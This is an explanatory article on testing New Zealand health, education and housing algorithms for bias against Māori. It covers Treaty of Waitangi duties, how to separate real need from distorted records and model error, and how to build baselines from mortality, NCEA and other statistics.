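# Assessing algorithms for bias against Māori: what New Zealand's social inequities mean for the test

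## Māori, the Treaty and what a bias assessment measures

Māori are the Indigenous people of New Zealand (Aotearoa in Māori), where they settled centuries before Europeans arrived. On average, they have worse recorded outcomes than other New Zealanders in health, education, income and criminal justice. Hospitals and government agencies use algorithms trained on those records, and a bias assessment tests whether such an algorithm is unfair to Māori. This is difficult because a difference between Māori and others in the algorithm's output may come from a real difference in need, distorted records or a fault in the algorithm, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

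### Population and age

Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, put the Māori population at 932,300 in June 2025, or 17.5% of the country, according to Waatea News' *Māori Population Nears One Million Mark* (2026). This figure includes everyone who identifies as Māori, many of whom also name another ethnicity. The number of people of Māori descent is larger. Stats NZ estimated it at about 1,036,000 in June 2023, according to RNZ's *Māori ethnic population nears one million* (2025), but some of these people do not identify as Māori.

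The Māori population is young, with a median age of 28 in 2025, against 38 for the country as a whole. Only about 75,000 Māori (8%) were 65 or older. Because older people fall ill more often, a raw comparison of all Māori with everyone else, who are older on average, hides part of any difference in health at a given age. The Māori population is also ageing, and Stats NZ expects around 180,000 Māori aged 65 and over by 2048. A hospital that fits a model to its current Māori patients will eventually be using it on noticeably older ones.

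### Te Tiriti o Waitangi and the duties of government

In 1840 Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed Te Tiriti o Waitangi (the Treaty of Waitangi). According to *Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), Article 1 establishes the Crown's authority to govern, Article 2 recognises the authority that chiefs already had over their lands and other taonga (treasured possessions), and Article 3 secures individual citizenship rights and equality under the law. Among other breaches of these terms, the Crown confiscated Māori land, which left families with less to farm, borrow against or leave to their children. The *Position statement on Equity, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, and Māori Health* (2023), by the health minister's official advisers, the Public Health Advisory Committee, traces present inequities in Māori health to the rapid colonisation that followed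 1840 and to generations of unequal institutions since. It reports that about 25% of Māori live in the most deprived tenth of areas, compared with about 5% of Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent). The government still has duties under the Treaty. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear Māori claims of Treaty breaches, and in 2019 the Tribunal recommended five principles for health care: Māori self-determination, equity, active protection, options and partnership. The committee explains that active protection requires the government to do everything practicable to achieve equitable health outcomes for Māori.

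How far such duties should reach into law is politically contested. In July 2026 the Tribunal strongly criticised the government's plan to change Treaty provisions in legislation and recommended an immediate pause (Tukaki, 2026, *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms*). By September the government had three new bills aimed at Treaty references (Tukaki, 2026, *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH*). Before that year's election, the parties' positions ranged from entrenching the Treaty to curbing its role in law and government (Rātana, 2026, *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi*). An assessor who bases a pass mark on a particular statutory clause would do well to record the date, because Parliament can change the clause without any change in the assessment's figures.

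### The terms, in one hospital

A hypothetical hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, 2,000 of them Māori. A model scores each patient on the day they leave, and those with high scores get extra care, a series of home visits from a nurse. The hospital's analysts trained the model on past records to predict who would make an unplanned return within 30 days. That recorded outcome is the *label*, the outcome a model learns to predict and is then tested against. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, or is recorded. Here it is 12% for Māori patients and 8% for the others.

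The difference between 12% and 8% is a *disparity*, a measured difference in outcome between groups, whatever its cause. It becomes an *inequity* when someone judges it avoidable and unfair, and that judgement can't be calculated. The Public Health Advisory Committee judges Māori health as a whole to be inequitable, partly because Māori death rates are higher than non-Māori rates at every level of deprivation. Poverty therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the committee attributes the rest to institutions that serve Pākehā better. The death rates come from 2000 to 2005, and deprivation scores describe areas, so two people in the same band can have quite different financial resources. The pattern is still evidence against attributing the whole disparity to income.

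The *baseline* is the disparity that existed in the setting before the algorithm was introduced. Suppose that ward nurses used their own judgement to choose who got home visits, and chose 9% of Māori patients and 8% of the others. An assessor should compare the model with those nurses, because almost any system, including a good one, would fail a comparison with a hospital that has no disparities.

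*Data and model bias in artificial intelligence for healthcare applications* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2022) includes the Ministry of Health's definitions of equality and equity. Equality is treating people in the same way, and equity is treating them fairly, which means adapting to their needs so that they can reach the same outcomes. Under equity, some patients will need far more resources than others. If the hospital's records are right and the model picks out exactly the patients who need nurse visits, 240 Māori patients and 640 others need them. A manager who wanted equal shares would give the 880 places to 8.8% of each group, or 176 Māori patients and 704 others. As a result, 64 Māori patients who needed visits would go without, and 64 other patients would get visits they did not need.

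"The same treatment" could also mean the same cut-off score for everyone, which in this hospital produces the 240 and the 640. People who argue for equality and people who argue for equity can both accept that result, but they disagree about putting ethnicity itself into the score. The Public Health Advisory Committee defends giving priority to Māori health as a Treaty obligation, and acknowledges that others call such measures racist or contrary to the country's egalitarian principles. Article 3 provides for equality under the law, which can be read either way.

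### Three different things called bias

Now drop the assumption that the records and the model are right. The analysts know only that the model flags 12% of Māori patients and 8% of the others. At least three hospitals could produce those figures. In all of them 8% of the other patients need the visits, 8% appear in the records as returning, and the model flags 8%. The figures for Māori patients differ:

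| Where the gap comes from | Need the visits | Recorded as returning | Flagged by the model | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unequal world | 12% | 12% | 12% | The causes of illness |
| Unequal recording | 8% | 12% | 12% | The label |
| Error added by the system | 8% | 8% | 12% | The model or its use |

Where the disparity reflects real inequality, more Māori patients need a nurse because, for example, they go home to colder houses or reached the hospital later in their illness. In that case the model's flags are accurate, and if the analysts adjusted it until the two rates matched, they would take care away from sick people. The hospital should keep the flags and pay for the visits, but the disparity will shrink only when someone deals with the housing and the late diagnoses.

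Unequal recording is a different problem. Māori patients in this town may have more trouble getting an appointment with a family doctor, so they come back to the hospital for repeat prescriptions that other patients collect elsewhere. The records then show more returns for Māori patients than for others with the same need for nursing. Retraining the model on another five years of such records would reproduce the gap, so the analysts have to change the label, for instance by counting only returns that a clinician judges serious.

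Records can also be wrong in the opposite direction. If the hospital is a long drive away, some Māori patients who get worse will stay at home, and a recorded rate of 12% could hide a true rate of 16%. If the true rate is 16%, the model in the example misses 80 Māori patients a year who need a nurse. Yogarajan and colleagues cite a well-known American case of this kind, described by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019. The designers of an algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need, and the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. An assessor who finds that a label is unreliable therefore still has to find out in which direction it is wrong.

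In the hospital where the system adds the error, the records match patients' needs, but the model's flags do not. The designers may have used an input, such as the number of past addresses, that is associated with illness among most patients but not among Māori patients, or the training data may have included too few Māori patients. Eighty Māori patients get visits they do not need, which wastes nurses' time. If the flag had triggered a fraud investigation, the same error would have wrongly put 80 people under suspicion. Here the remedy is to change the model, by using different inputs, training it on more Māori patients, or moving the cut-off.

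The error may also enter after the model produces a score, where an assessor who tested only the model would not find it. Brown and colleagues define an algorithmic system as an iterative decision-making process driven by "humans, data, and computational algorithms", and they include the motives for building it and the decisions people make with its output. If nurses arrange the visits by telephone on weekday mornings, patients who work those hours will miss the call, however accurate their scores are.

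Comparing the flags with the records shows only the model's own errors. The model agrees perfectly with its label both in the hospital where the world is unequal and in the one where the records are unequal, so any accuracy test built on that label will give both the same clean result. To tell them apart, the assessor needs evidence from outside the label, such as a clinician's review of a sample of patient notes, data on deaths at home, or a survey of patients who never came back. This evidence is even more necessary for most real systems, which will combine an unequal world, unequal records and model errors.

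People who use the word "bias" for different items in the table can misunderstand one another. Brown and colleagues adopt a definition of algorithmic bias as output that benefits or disadvantages some groups without justification. By that definition, the model in the unequal world is unbiased, because need justifies the flags. They also define "colonising bias" as prejudice or injustice against an Indigenous group that results from colonisation and leads to bad outcomes for the group. If colonisation led to the colder houses, colonising bias is present in that same hospital. Both descriptions are accurate, so an assessor who writes only "biased" or "unbiased" doesn't tell the managers what to fix.

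A biased model may still be worth having. In the example with the concealed 16%, the nurses used to pick 9% of Māori patients. If every visit went to someone who needed it, the nurses missed 140 Māori patients a year who needed one, and the model misses 80. Although its label is biased against Māori, the model still narrows the inequity. The hospital should repair the label, but switching the model off in the meantime would make things worse.

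### Why an American test does not transfer unchanged

Yogarajan and colleagues point out that researchers developed the common fairness measures mainly for the United States population, and that the legal and ethical principles for judging fairness vary from place to place. One of the measures they tried on New Zealand data, the disparate impact score, comes from American employment law. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer may then try to justify. The hospital's model flags other patients at two-thirds of the Māori rate, so under this rule it counts as adverse to non-Māori. In the unequal world, that result is a false alarm. Where the records conceal Māori need, the model is biased against Māori, but the rule still indicates bias against non-Māori.

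The standard test's groups are also hard to apply in New Zealand. The test puts each person on one side of a comparison. Yogarajan and colleagues do this when they compare New Zealand Europeans, as the privileged group, with Māori and Pacific people. But RNZ reported that 53% of Māori in the 2023 Census also identified with a European ethnicity. Someone has to decide which side to put these people on before calculating a ratio. Imported models add another difficulty because their developers will usually have trained them on data that included no Māori patients.

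Measures built on anti-discrimination law compare how a system treats individuals from different groups, which is roughly what Article 3 of the Treaty covers. Article 2 concerns the authority of Māori as a people over what is theirs, and Brown and colleagues note that the Waitangi Tribunal has recognised that data may be taonga. They conclude that algorithms that use Māori data or are applied to Māori should be subject to Māori laws and governance. A ratio of error rates can't show whether a hospital has met that standard. These measures can still be useful for the narrower question of who gets flagged and who gets missed, provided the assessor has first defined the groups and the label.

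Yogarajan and colleagues want a high degree of Māori control from the design stage onwards, so Māori should take part in every step of an assessment and not only in the verdict. The steps depend on one another, and a workable order is:

1. Measure the baseline in the setting where the algorithm will operate.
2. Decide who counts as Māori in the data.
3. Check the label against evidence from outside it.
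4. Choose a fairness measure that suits the decision and the base rates.
5. Calculate the result for Māori, with its margin of uncertainty.
6. Decide whether ethnicity may be an input.
7. Settle who judges the result, and keep measuring while the system is in use.

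## Measuring the health gap before testing a health system

Before the hypothetical hospital introduced the model, its nurses chose 9% of Māori patients and 8% of other patients for home visits. A baseline needs these figures and a measure of how ill each group was. Nearly equal shares would be reasonable if the two groups were equally ill, but badly wrong if Māori were much sicker.

National figures show that Māori are in worse health on average, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the outcome measured, the comparison group and the adjustments made. An assessor who uses a published figure needs to know all three.

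### Life expectancy

Stats NZ puts Māori life expectancy at birth at 75.8 years for 2022–2024, according to 1News' *Māori see highest increase in life expectancy* (2025), compared with 82.8 for people of European or Other ethnicities and 81.8 for the whole country. In the 17 years since 2005–2007, Māori have gained 3.1 years and each of the other main groups about 1.5, so the gap has narrowed by roughly a year and a half, to seven years. At that pace, closing it would take more than 70 years. Gains have slowed for every group over the past five years, according to RNZ's *Māori life expectancy increases more than other ethnic group*, although Māori gains are still among the largest.

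The life expectancy gap is wider for men than for women. Calculate.co.nz's *NZ life expectancy* reproduces the Stats NZ table by sex, in which Māori men can expect 73.7 years and European or Other men 81.3, a difference of 7.6 years. For women the figures are 78.0 and 84.4, a difference of 6.4. The gap among men remains at age 65, when a Māori man can expect another 15.6 years and a European or Other man 19.9.

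These comparisons already account for the Māori population being younger. Health New Zealand's *Technical Report Life Expectancy* (2024) explains that statisticians take the death rates at each age in one period and apply them to an imaginary group of newborns. The number of Māori who are 20 or 70 doesn't affect the result. The result isn't a forecast for a baby born today, because death rates will change over that baby's life.

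The size of the gap depends on the comparison group. Stats NZ counts a person who is both Māori and European in both groups, which narrows the gap between them. Health New Zealand, the agency that runs the public hospitals, compares Māori with people who are neither Māori nor Pacific. An unsigned online table, *Overall Life Expectancy Analysis (2018-2022)*, gives both comparisons by district. In Counties Manukau, which includes south Auckland, Māori life expectancy was 75.8 years, 7.7 years below the European or Other figure and 8.5 years below the figure for people neither Māori nor Pacific. In Nelson Marlborough, at the top of the South Island, Māori life expectancy was 81.8 years and the wider of the two gaps was only 1.6 years. An assessor at Nelson Hospital who used the national gap of seven years as the baseline would greatly overstate the local gap.

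### Causes of early death

The nurses' union, NZNO, reports in *Call for more equitable health delivery* (2026) that Māori are 1.6 times as likely as non-Māori to die from cancer. It gives similar ratios for ischaemic heart disease and stroke, chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and diabetes, and names self-harm as the leading cause of years of life lost among young Māori. The union was campaigning before an election and did not say which years its ratios cover. Official figures by cause are slow to appear. The cancer death rates in the Ministry of Health's *Tatau Kahukura Māori health chart book 2024* (2024) cover 2016–18.

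Doctors can prevent, slow or treat many of these illnesses. Health researchers therefore count *amenable mortality*, meaning deaths before age 75 from conditions that health care can treat or prevent. Better or earlier care could have reduced a gap in these deaths, although some of the patients would have died even with the best care available.

### Care that people go without

Nearly all New Zealand adults pay a fee to see a general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who also refers patients to hospital specialists. In 2024/25, cost kept 18.7% of Māori adults from visiting a GP at some point in the year, compared with 14.5% of European or Other adults, according to the Ministry of Health's *Publication of results from the 2024/25 New Zealand Health Survey* (2025). Figure.NZ's *New Zealand adults who did not visit a GP due to owing …* covers people who stayed away because they owed their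 clinic money, and its *New Zealand adults who did not visit a GP due to wait …* covers delays, using an older survey.

| Reason for not visiting a GP | Year | Māori | European/Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, all adults | 2024/25 | 18.7% | 14.5% | 1.3 |
| Debt to the clinic, women | 2024/25 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| Debt to the clinic, men | 2024/25 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 2.8 |
| Long wait, women | 2022/23 | 27.9% | 23.6% | 1.2 |
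| Long wait, men | 2022/23 | 19.5% | 17.9% | 1.1 |

The gap between Māori and other people is smallest for long waits, the most common barrier to care, and large for debt and lack of transport, which affect few people. *Unmet need for GP services due to a lack of transport*, from the environmental health research programme EHINZ, reports that 4.6% of Māori adults and 3.0% of Māori children missed a GP visit for this reason in 2024/25. After adjustment for age and sex, the problem was 2.6 times as common among Māori children as among other children (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.8), so the excess could be slight or very large.

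Cost has become a bigger obstacle for the country as a whole. News Wire's *NZ Health Survey 2025/26, distress up, smoking below 6%* (2026) reports that cost kept 17.1% of all adults from a GP in 2025/26, up from 10.2% in 2020/21, a rise of two-thirds. But the Ministry's figure for 2019/20 was 13.4%, and the rise from that year is little more than a quarter. Anyone who describes a trend in a baseline should show all the years in between.

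The gap in preventive care is widening among children. Healthcare Today's *New Zealand* (November 2026) reported a Ministry of Health finding that vaccination rates had fallen more sharply for Māori and Pacific children than for others.

Evidence about the quality of care is more limited than evidence about access. NZNO cites studies in which Māori children with cancer were less likely than others to survive after diagnosis. Worse treatment could explain this, but so could later diagnosis or a different mix of cancers. The union also cites a 2026 poll of Māori voters in which 67% had delayed or gone without health care in the past year and almost a third did not trust the system to give them the care they needed. The poll is informative about Māori experience, but it can't be used to measure a disparity because it included only Māori. Some groups, including disabled Māori, are probably worse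 off than any of these averages. *Māori Disabled Tamariki Still Being Failed by Health System* (Husband, 2026) reports that the Health Quality & Safety Commission found deep and continuing inequities for disabled Māori.

All these surveys rely on people knowing that they needed a doctor. A man with undiagnosed diabetes who feels well will not report a missed visit. Figure.NZ notes that the Health Survey also leaves out prisoners, people in long-term hospital care and homeless people. A quarter of the adults approached for it in 2024/25 did not take part.

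### Ten years of amenable deaths

Death records avoid most of these problems, because the state registers a death whether or not the person ever saw a doctor. In *Is ethnicity an independent predictor of health need?*, Teng, McLeod and Crengle (2026) used these records to ask whether poverty and existing illness fully explain the health gap between Māori and Europeans.

The researchers used the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), Stats NZ's research database, which links de-identified government records and surveys about the whole population. For 30 June of each year from 2009 to 2018, they identified everyone under 75 who was living in New Zealand, based on recent activity in tax, health, education or accident insurance records. They noted each person's age, sex, ethnicity, address, income and recent hospital diagnoses, then recorded who died of an amenable cause over the next twelve months.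 The ten groups together covered about 42 million person-years (one person followed for one year) and 52,371 amenable deaths, or 124 deaths per 100,000 person-years.

The raw rate was 161 per 100,000 for Māori and 119 for Europeans, a ratio of 1.35. These figures count people who are both Māori and European in both groups. For the main analysis, Teng and colleagues used *prioritised ethnicity*, which assigns each person to one group by a fixed order with Māori first. They also included only ages 25 to 74, about 26.5 million person-years, because they had compiled incomes only from age 25. These two changes raise the unadjusted ratio to 1.66 without any change in people's health, which is a good reason to report the age range and ethnicity rule beside every ratio.

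The method was logistic regression, which models the odds of death (the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving) as

log(odds of death) = b₀ + b₁ × Māori + b₂ × age group + b₃ × sex + …

where "Māori" is 1 for Māori and 0 for Europeans, with similar terms for the other ethnic groups. The odds ratio for Māori is e raised to the power b₁. It compares the odds for Māori with the odds for Europeans who are alike in everything else in the equation. Because amenable deaths are rare, the odds and the probability are almost the same number, so an odds ratio of 1.46 means a risk roughly 46% higher.

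Teng and colleagues added characteristics one at a time and recalculated the ratio at each step:

| Characteristics held equal | Odds ratio, Māori to European | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.62–1.69 |
| Age and sex | 2.49 | 2.44–2.54 |
| Also rurality | 2.46 | 2.40–2.51 |
| Also deprivation of the area | 1.91 | 1.87–1.95 |
| Also personal income over five years | 1.84 | 1.80–1.89 |
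| Also recorded illness | 1.46 | 1.43–1.50 |

### Why adjusting for age widens the gap

Amenable deaths are about 18 times as common at 65 to 74 as at 25 to 34. A young population therefore has few such deaths overall, even if its members die at a high rate for their age. Some invented figures show how much this can hide:

| | Ages 25–54 | Ages 55–74 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of European adults | 60% | 40% | 100% |
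| European deaths per 100,000 | 60 | 400 | 196 |
| Share of Māori adults | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Māori deaths per 100,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 320 |

At every age Māori die at 2.5 times the European rate, but their overall death rate is only about 1.6 times as high (320 per 100,000 compared with 196). The usual correction is to give both groups the same age mix. With the European mix, the Māori rate would be 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 490 per 100,000, which is again 2.5 times the European rate. Regression has much the same effect because it compares people within age bands.

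Age adjustment can also shrink a gap. In 2025/26, 25.2% of Māori adults reported high or very high psychological distress, compared with 15.9% of all adults, according to *NZ health trends* (Almeida, 2026). But distress is most common among the young, at 25.4% of all people aged 15 to 24, and Māori adults are younger than average. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to age, so an analyst can't assume that an unadjusted figure is a conservative estimate.

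The later steps in the study lower the ratio because Māori more often live in deprived areas, have low incomes and have serious illness on record, all of which are associated with a higher risk of death. Adding area deprivation lowers the ratio from 2.46 to 1.91, and adding illness lowers it from 1.84 to 1.46. Income appears to matter little only because it was added after deprivation, which had already accounted for much of the same hardship. If Teng and colleagues had added income first, it would probably have lowered the ratio more. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to place, how much to income and how much to illness.

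### What the 1.46 supports

Scimex's *Ethnicity is an independent predictor of health needs in NZ*, the press release for the study, gives the remaining difference as "43–50% higher" death rates. That range is the confidence interval, which accounts for chance in the number of deaths but not for anything missing from the equation.

Statistical significance doesn't help much either, because with 26.5 million person-years, almost any real difference will be significant. Ethnicity improved the fit of the model with a p-value below 0.001, but so did every other variable, including rurality, where no category raised the odds by more than 10%. The size of the ratio is what counts, and 1.46 is large for a group of several hundred thousand people. The ratio is far less informative about one patient than their recorded illness, since people with the heaviest burden of illness had about 49 times the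 odds of death of those with none on record.

Teng and colleagues measured illness with the M3 index, which was developed in New Zealand and is based on hospital diagnoses from the previous five years. Anyone not admitted to hospital in that time scores zero. These people accounted for 91% of the person-years and 38% of the amenable deaths (about 20,000). Many of them must have been ill, but the index scores them the same as healthy people. If Māori with heart disease or diabetes are less likely to reach a hospital, as the figures on cost and transport make plausible, part of the 1.46 reflects their unrecorded illness.

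The analysis can also miss differences in poverty, because it sorts areas into fifths by deprivation and treats everyone in a fifth as equally deprived. According to the Public Health Advisory Committee's figures, Māori are heavily concentrated in the most deprived tenth of areas. Within the most deprived fifth, Māori are therefore probably more likely than Europeans to live in the poorer half. The analysis also leaves out wealth and smoking. The Ministry of Health found that 15.0% of Māori adults smoked daily in 2024/25, compared with 5.7% of European or Other adults.

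Teng and colleagues doubt that better measures would change much. They point out that personal income moved the ratio only from 1.91 to 1.84, and that an index built from prescriptions had improved the prediction of deaths by only 0.2–0.5% over M3. The income argument has some force, but the prescription argument is weaker because people who can't afford a GP get fewer prescriptions as well as fewer referrals, so both indexes may miss the same patients. The estimated effect of ethnicity could also be too small, as Teng and colleagues expect it would be if the IDI undercounts Māori.

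The study's main claim is about prediction, so none of this defeats it. A marker of need does not have to cause that need. Even if the whole of the 1.46 came from undiagnosed diabetes and unmeasured poverty, a health agency that knew only a person's age, sex, address, income and hospital diagnoses would still underestimate the average risk for Māori, and knowing ethnicity would correct part of the error. Critics of ethnic targeting can reply that better data on illness and wealth might make the marker unnecessary. That is a reasonable prediction, and it fits the 2024 Cabinet directive that agencies consider other markers of need, but a service would need those data for everyone before it could use them.

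The study cannot show that racism or poor treatment accounts for the remainder. It argues that ethnicity captures effects of racism that government records measure badly, but it also states that the analysis did not seek to trace causes. Evidence for a particular cause would have to come from other work, such as a comparison of the treatment given to Māori and European patients with the same diagnosis at the same stage. The figures for other groups are another reason not to read the odds ratio as a measure of discrimination. Asian New Zealanders had an odds ratio of 0.54, and few people would conclude that the health system favours them over Europeans. A funder who accepts ethnicity as a marker of higher need among Māori also has to decide how to treat it as a marker of lower need among Asian New Zealanders.

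### Confounding, or part of the inequity?

Statisticians adjust for a *confounder*, a factor that distorts a comparison because it affects the outcome and differs between the groups for reasons outside the question. Age is close to a pure case. A 30-year-old is less likely to die than a 70-year-old, and nobody would call that an injustice. (Even age is not perfectly clean, since early death is one reason why few Māori are old.)

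Deprivation, by contrast, may be one of the causes of the inequity. If the Crown's confiscation of land left Māori families poorer, and poverty made them ill, then comparing only Māori and Europeans who are equally poor leaves out that part of the gap. Adjusting for recorded illness can also hide part of the gap, because illness is a later result of the same causes. For example, a Māori man might put off seeing a GP for ten years because of the cost, develop kidney failure and die at 60. If the analyst holds recorded illness equal, he is compared with Europeans who also have kidney failure, so the ten years of missed care, which the health system might have prevented, no longer count towards the gap.

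Māori therefore die of treatable conditions 2.49 times as often as Europeans of the same age and sex. Calling 1.46 the "real" gap would treat poverty and avoidable illness as unrelated to inequity. NZNO cites research in which Māori in the most deprived areas were 2.7 times as likely to develop diabetes as Māori in the least deprived. That is good evidence that deprivation matters a great deal to Māori health, but it does not show whether the deprivation itself was fair.

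The adjusted figure is still useful to a planner who already pays clinics more for poor and sick patients, as the revised general practice formula announced for July 2026 is meant to do. That planner needs to know what the extra money doesn't cover. Adding a weight of 2.49 for Māori ethnicity to the weights for deprivation and illness would pay for the same hardship twice. The relevant figure is nearer 1.46, and it also shows whether leaving ethnicity out of the formula loses anything.

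### Building the baseline

An assessor should begin with an outcome that people can have without using a service. Visits, prescriptions, admissions and spending don't qualify, because someone kept away by the fee looks healthy on all of these measures. Amenable mortality does qualify, but it leaves out conditions that disable or distress people without killing them, and Teng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider it a poor measure of how a health system performs. For a mental health service or a hip replacement list, a population survey of symptoms would be a better choice.

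There are also few deaths to count. At the national rate of 161 per 100,000, a district with 20,000 Māori residents under 75 would have about 32 amenable deaths a year, though chance alone could move the count between 21 and 43. Combining three years would give about 97 deaths and reduce the margin of error from roughly 35% to 20%. The Ministry of Health combines three years of administrative data in this way in its chart book. A single hospital may have to use regional or national figures to estimate the size of the gap, and its own patients' records to see who gets care now.

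The next step is to adjust for age, and normally for sex, and to report the ratio before and after. The assessor should report the rates alongside the ratios, because a doubled risk of a rare event may involve fewer people than a small increase in a common one. Further adjustments should be added one at a time, as in the study by Teng and colleagues, with a sentence explaining whether each factor is a confounder or a likely part of the inequity. The assessor should do the same with the other half of the baseline. In the hypothetical hospital, that means checking whether the nurses' 9% and 8% would change if the patients being compared were the same age.

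Finally, the assessor has to say which gap the algorithm will be compared with, and to say it before seeing the algorithm's results. Otherwise it is easy to pick the figure that makes the system look best. The purpose of the comparison decides the matter:

| Purpose of the comparison | What to hold equal | Ratio in the national study |
|---|---|---|
| To check the overall share of Māori adults selected | Nothing | 1.66 |
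| To see whether the system narrows or widens the inequity | Age and sex | 2.49 |
| To see whether a system that already uses deprivation, income and diagnoses still misses need | All the recorded characteristics | 1.46 |

Suppose a national model selects adults aged 25 to 74 for a heart check, and selects Māori at 1.5 times the European rate. This is a raw ratio, so it should be compared with 1.66, not with 1.46, which would make it look about right. If the model selects Māori at twice the European rate within each age band, that ratio should be compared with 2.49. Both comparisons suggest that the model offers Māori too few checks. They justify a closer look but don't set a quota, because the need for heart checks may not follow the same ratio as deaths from all treatable conditions. The assessor would want the figures for heart disease alone before asking the developers to change anything.

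## Measuring the gaps in education, income and housing

An algorithm used in schools, welfare or housing needs its own baseline, because a gap in death rates doesn't show how many Māori students should be passing an exam. Some school figures, like hospital records, leave out people who have dropped out of the system, although school results look easier to measure than health because nearly every teenager enrols somewhere and the state records who passes.

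### Qualifications and university entrance

Most senior students work towards the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA), whose three levels they normally take in Years 11, 12 and 13. University Entrance is a separate award, which requires Level 3, literacy and numeracy, and enough credits in each of three approved subjects. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) runs both. These results come from NZQA's *Annual Report NCEA, University Entrance and NZ Scholarship Data and Statistics* (2026), with gaps in percentage points:

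| Qualification | Māori, 2016 | European, 2016 | Gap | Māori, 2025 | European, 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Year 11 | 79.5% | 90.9% | 11.4 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 16.0 |
| Level 2, Year 12 | 70.9% | 82.2% | 11.3 | 65.4% | 78.2% | 12.8 |
| Level 3, Year 13 | 50.2% | 68.6% | 18.4 | 62.4% | 74.2% | 11.8 |
| University Entrance, Year 13 | 28.1% | 55.6% | 27.5 | 33.7% | 56.6% | 22.9 |

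The gap has narrowed by more than a third at Level 3 and by about a sixth for University Entrance, but has widened slightly at Level 2. At Level 1, where the figures cover only students who entered a full programme, the gap rose from 13.1 points in 2023 to 17.2 in 2024. In 2024 the government made new literacy and numeracy requirements, known as the co-requisite, compulsory for every NCEA certificate, and schools began teaching a revised Level 1. NZQA didn't start marking the writing test by machine until 2025, so anyone comparing 2023 with 2026 could blame machine marking for a gap that already existed. The years 2020 to 2022 are also a poor starting point, because NZQA awarded extra credits during the pandemic.

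The Year 13 figures leave out everyone who left school earlier. NZQA also follows each Year 11 group for three years and keeps the leavers in the count. Of the students who began Year 11 in 2023, 21.4% of Māori and 43.2% of Europeans had University Entrance by the end of 2025. The Māori rate is half the European rate on this measure, compared with three-fifths in the Year 13 figures. The Level 3 gap is also wider, at 16.9 points rather than 11.8. Māori attainment of Level 3 has still risen since 2016, from 33.6% to 40.0%, so weaker students leaving before Year 13 can't fully explain the improvement. A university testing an algorithm for choosing whom to recruit should use these figures, because the students it fails to reach include some who left school before Year 13.

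Neither set of figures counts Cambridge exams or the International Baccalaureate, which some schools offer instead of NCEA. If European students take these more often than Māori students, the true gap is wider. The Ministry of Education's statistics on school leavers, described in Education Counts' *School leavers' attainment and destinations* (2026), include these qualifications.

### Between Level 3 and university

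University Entrance requires Level 3, so dividing the University Entrance rate by the Level 3 rate gives the share of students with Level 3 who also qualify for university. In 2025 that share was 54% for Māori and 76% for Europeans. If Māori students with Level 3 had gained University Entrance at the European rate, 47.6% of Māori in Year 13 would have had it, and the gap would have been 9.0 percentage points instead of 22.9. Most of the Year 13 gap therefore arises among students who have already passed Level 3.

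The choice of subjects is a likely reason. A student can pass Level 3 with credits that don't count towards University Entrance. Streaming (sorting students into classes by their judged ability) or a teacher's low expectations can keep a capable student out of the approved subjects. A student who wants an apprenticeship may also choose not to take them. Pass rates can't be used to separate these explanations. To do that, a researcher would have to compare which classes schools put Māori and European students in when their earlier marks were the same.

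The courses students take differ between schools. At Level 2, external achievement standards, which include the national exams, make up 28.9% of results at schools whose students face the fewest socio-economic barriers and 11.2% at schools whose students face the most. A course-recommendation system trained on past enrolments would reproduce any effects that streaming and low expectations had on those enrolments.

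### Māori students taught in te reo Māori

The Māori average does not show the large difference between students taught mainly in te reo Māori (the Māori language) and those taught mainly in English. In 2025, 52.0% of Māori Year 13 students taught mainly in te reo Māori gained University Entrance (344 of 662), compared with 23.6% of those taught mainly in English. At Level 3, the rates were 78.4% and 56.3% respectively.

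RNZ's *Kaupapa Māori students more likely to get NCEA merit and excellence endorsements* reported in 2024 on 64 kaupapa Māori schools, which teach according to Māori principles. Most were in the most disadvantaged third of schools, but their students did better than students of all backgrounds at English-medium schools in that third.

That comparison addresses the most obvious objection, that the schools have richer students. It does not rule out that the families who choose them are unusually committed to education, or that struggling students move to other schools. The numbers are also small, and the University Entrance rate rose by 11 points in a single year. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that low attainment is a fixed characteristic of Māori students. A model that treated all Māori students as one group would probably underestimate those taught in te reo Māori,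 so an assessor should report its errors separately for them.

### Income and housing

Adjusting for age widens the gap in deaths, but it is likely to narrow the gap in home ownership, because people tend to buy homes as they get older. Suppose that, among both Māori and other adults, 20% of those under 40 and 70% of those 40 or over own a home. If 60% of Māori adults are under 40, compared with 40% of other adults, then 40% of Māori adults and 50% of other adults own a home. The ten-point gap in this example is entirely due to age. In reality there may also be a gap at every age.

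Other economic measures can also mislead. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who don't have a job. It leaves out anyone who has given up looking, so an assessor should report it next to the share of all adults who have a job. Household income needs adjusting for the number of people who live on it. Even then, two families with equal incomes can have very different rents and debts, so statisticians also measure child material hardship by asking what a household goes without.

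Measures of crowding compare the number of bedrooms with the number, ages and relationships of the people in a home. A home can count as crowded because grandparents choose to live with their family, or because the family can't afford anything bigger. The disparity is the same in both cases, but only the second is clearly an inequity. The difference matters a great deal for a system that ranks families for public housing, but hardly matters for one that predicts infections, because illness spreads in both homes.

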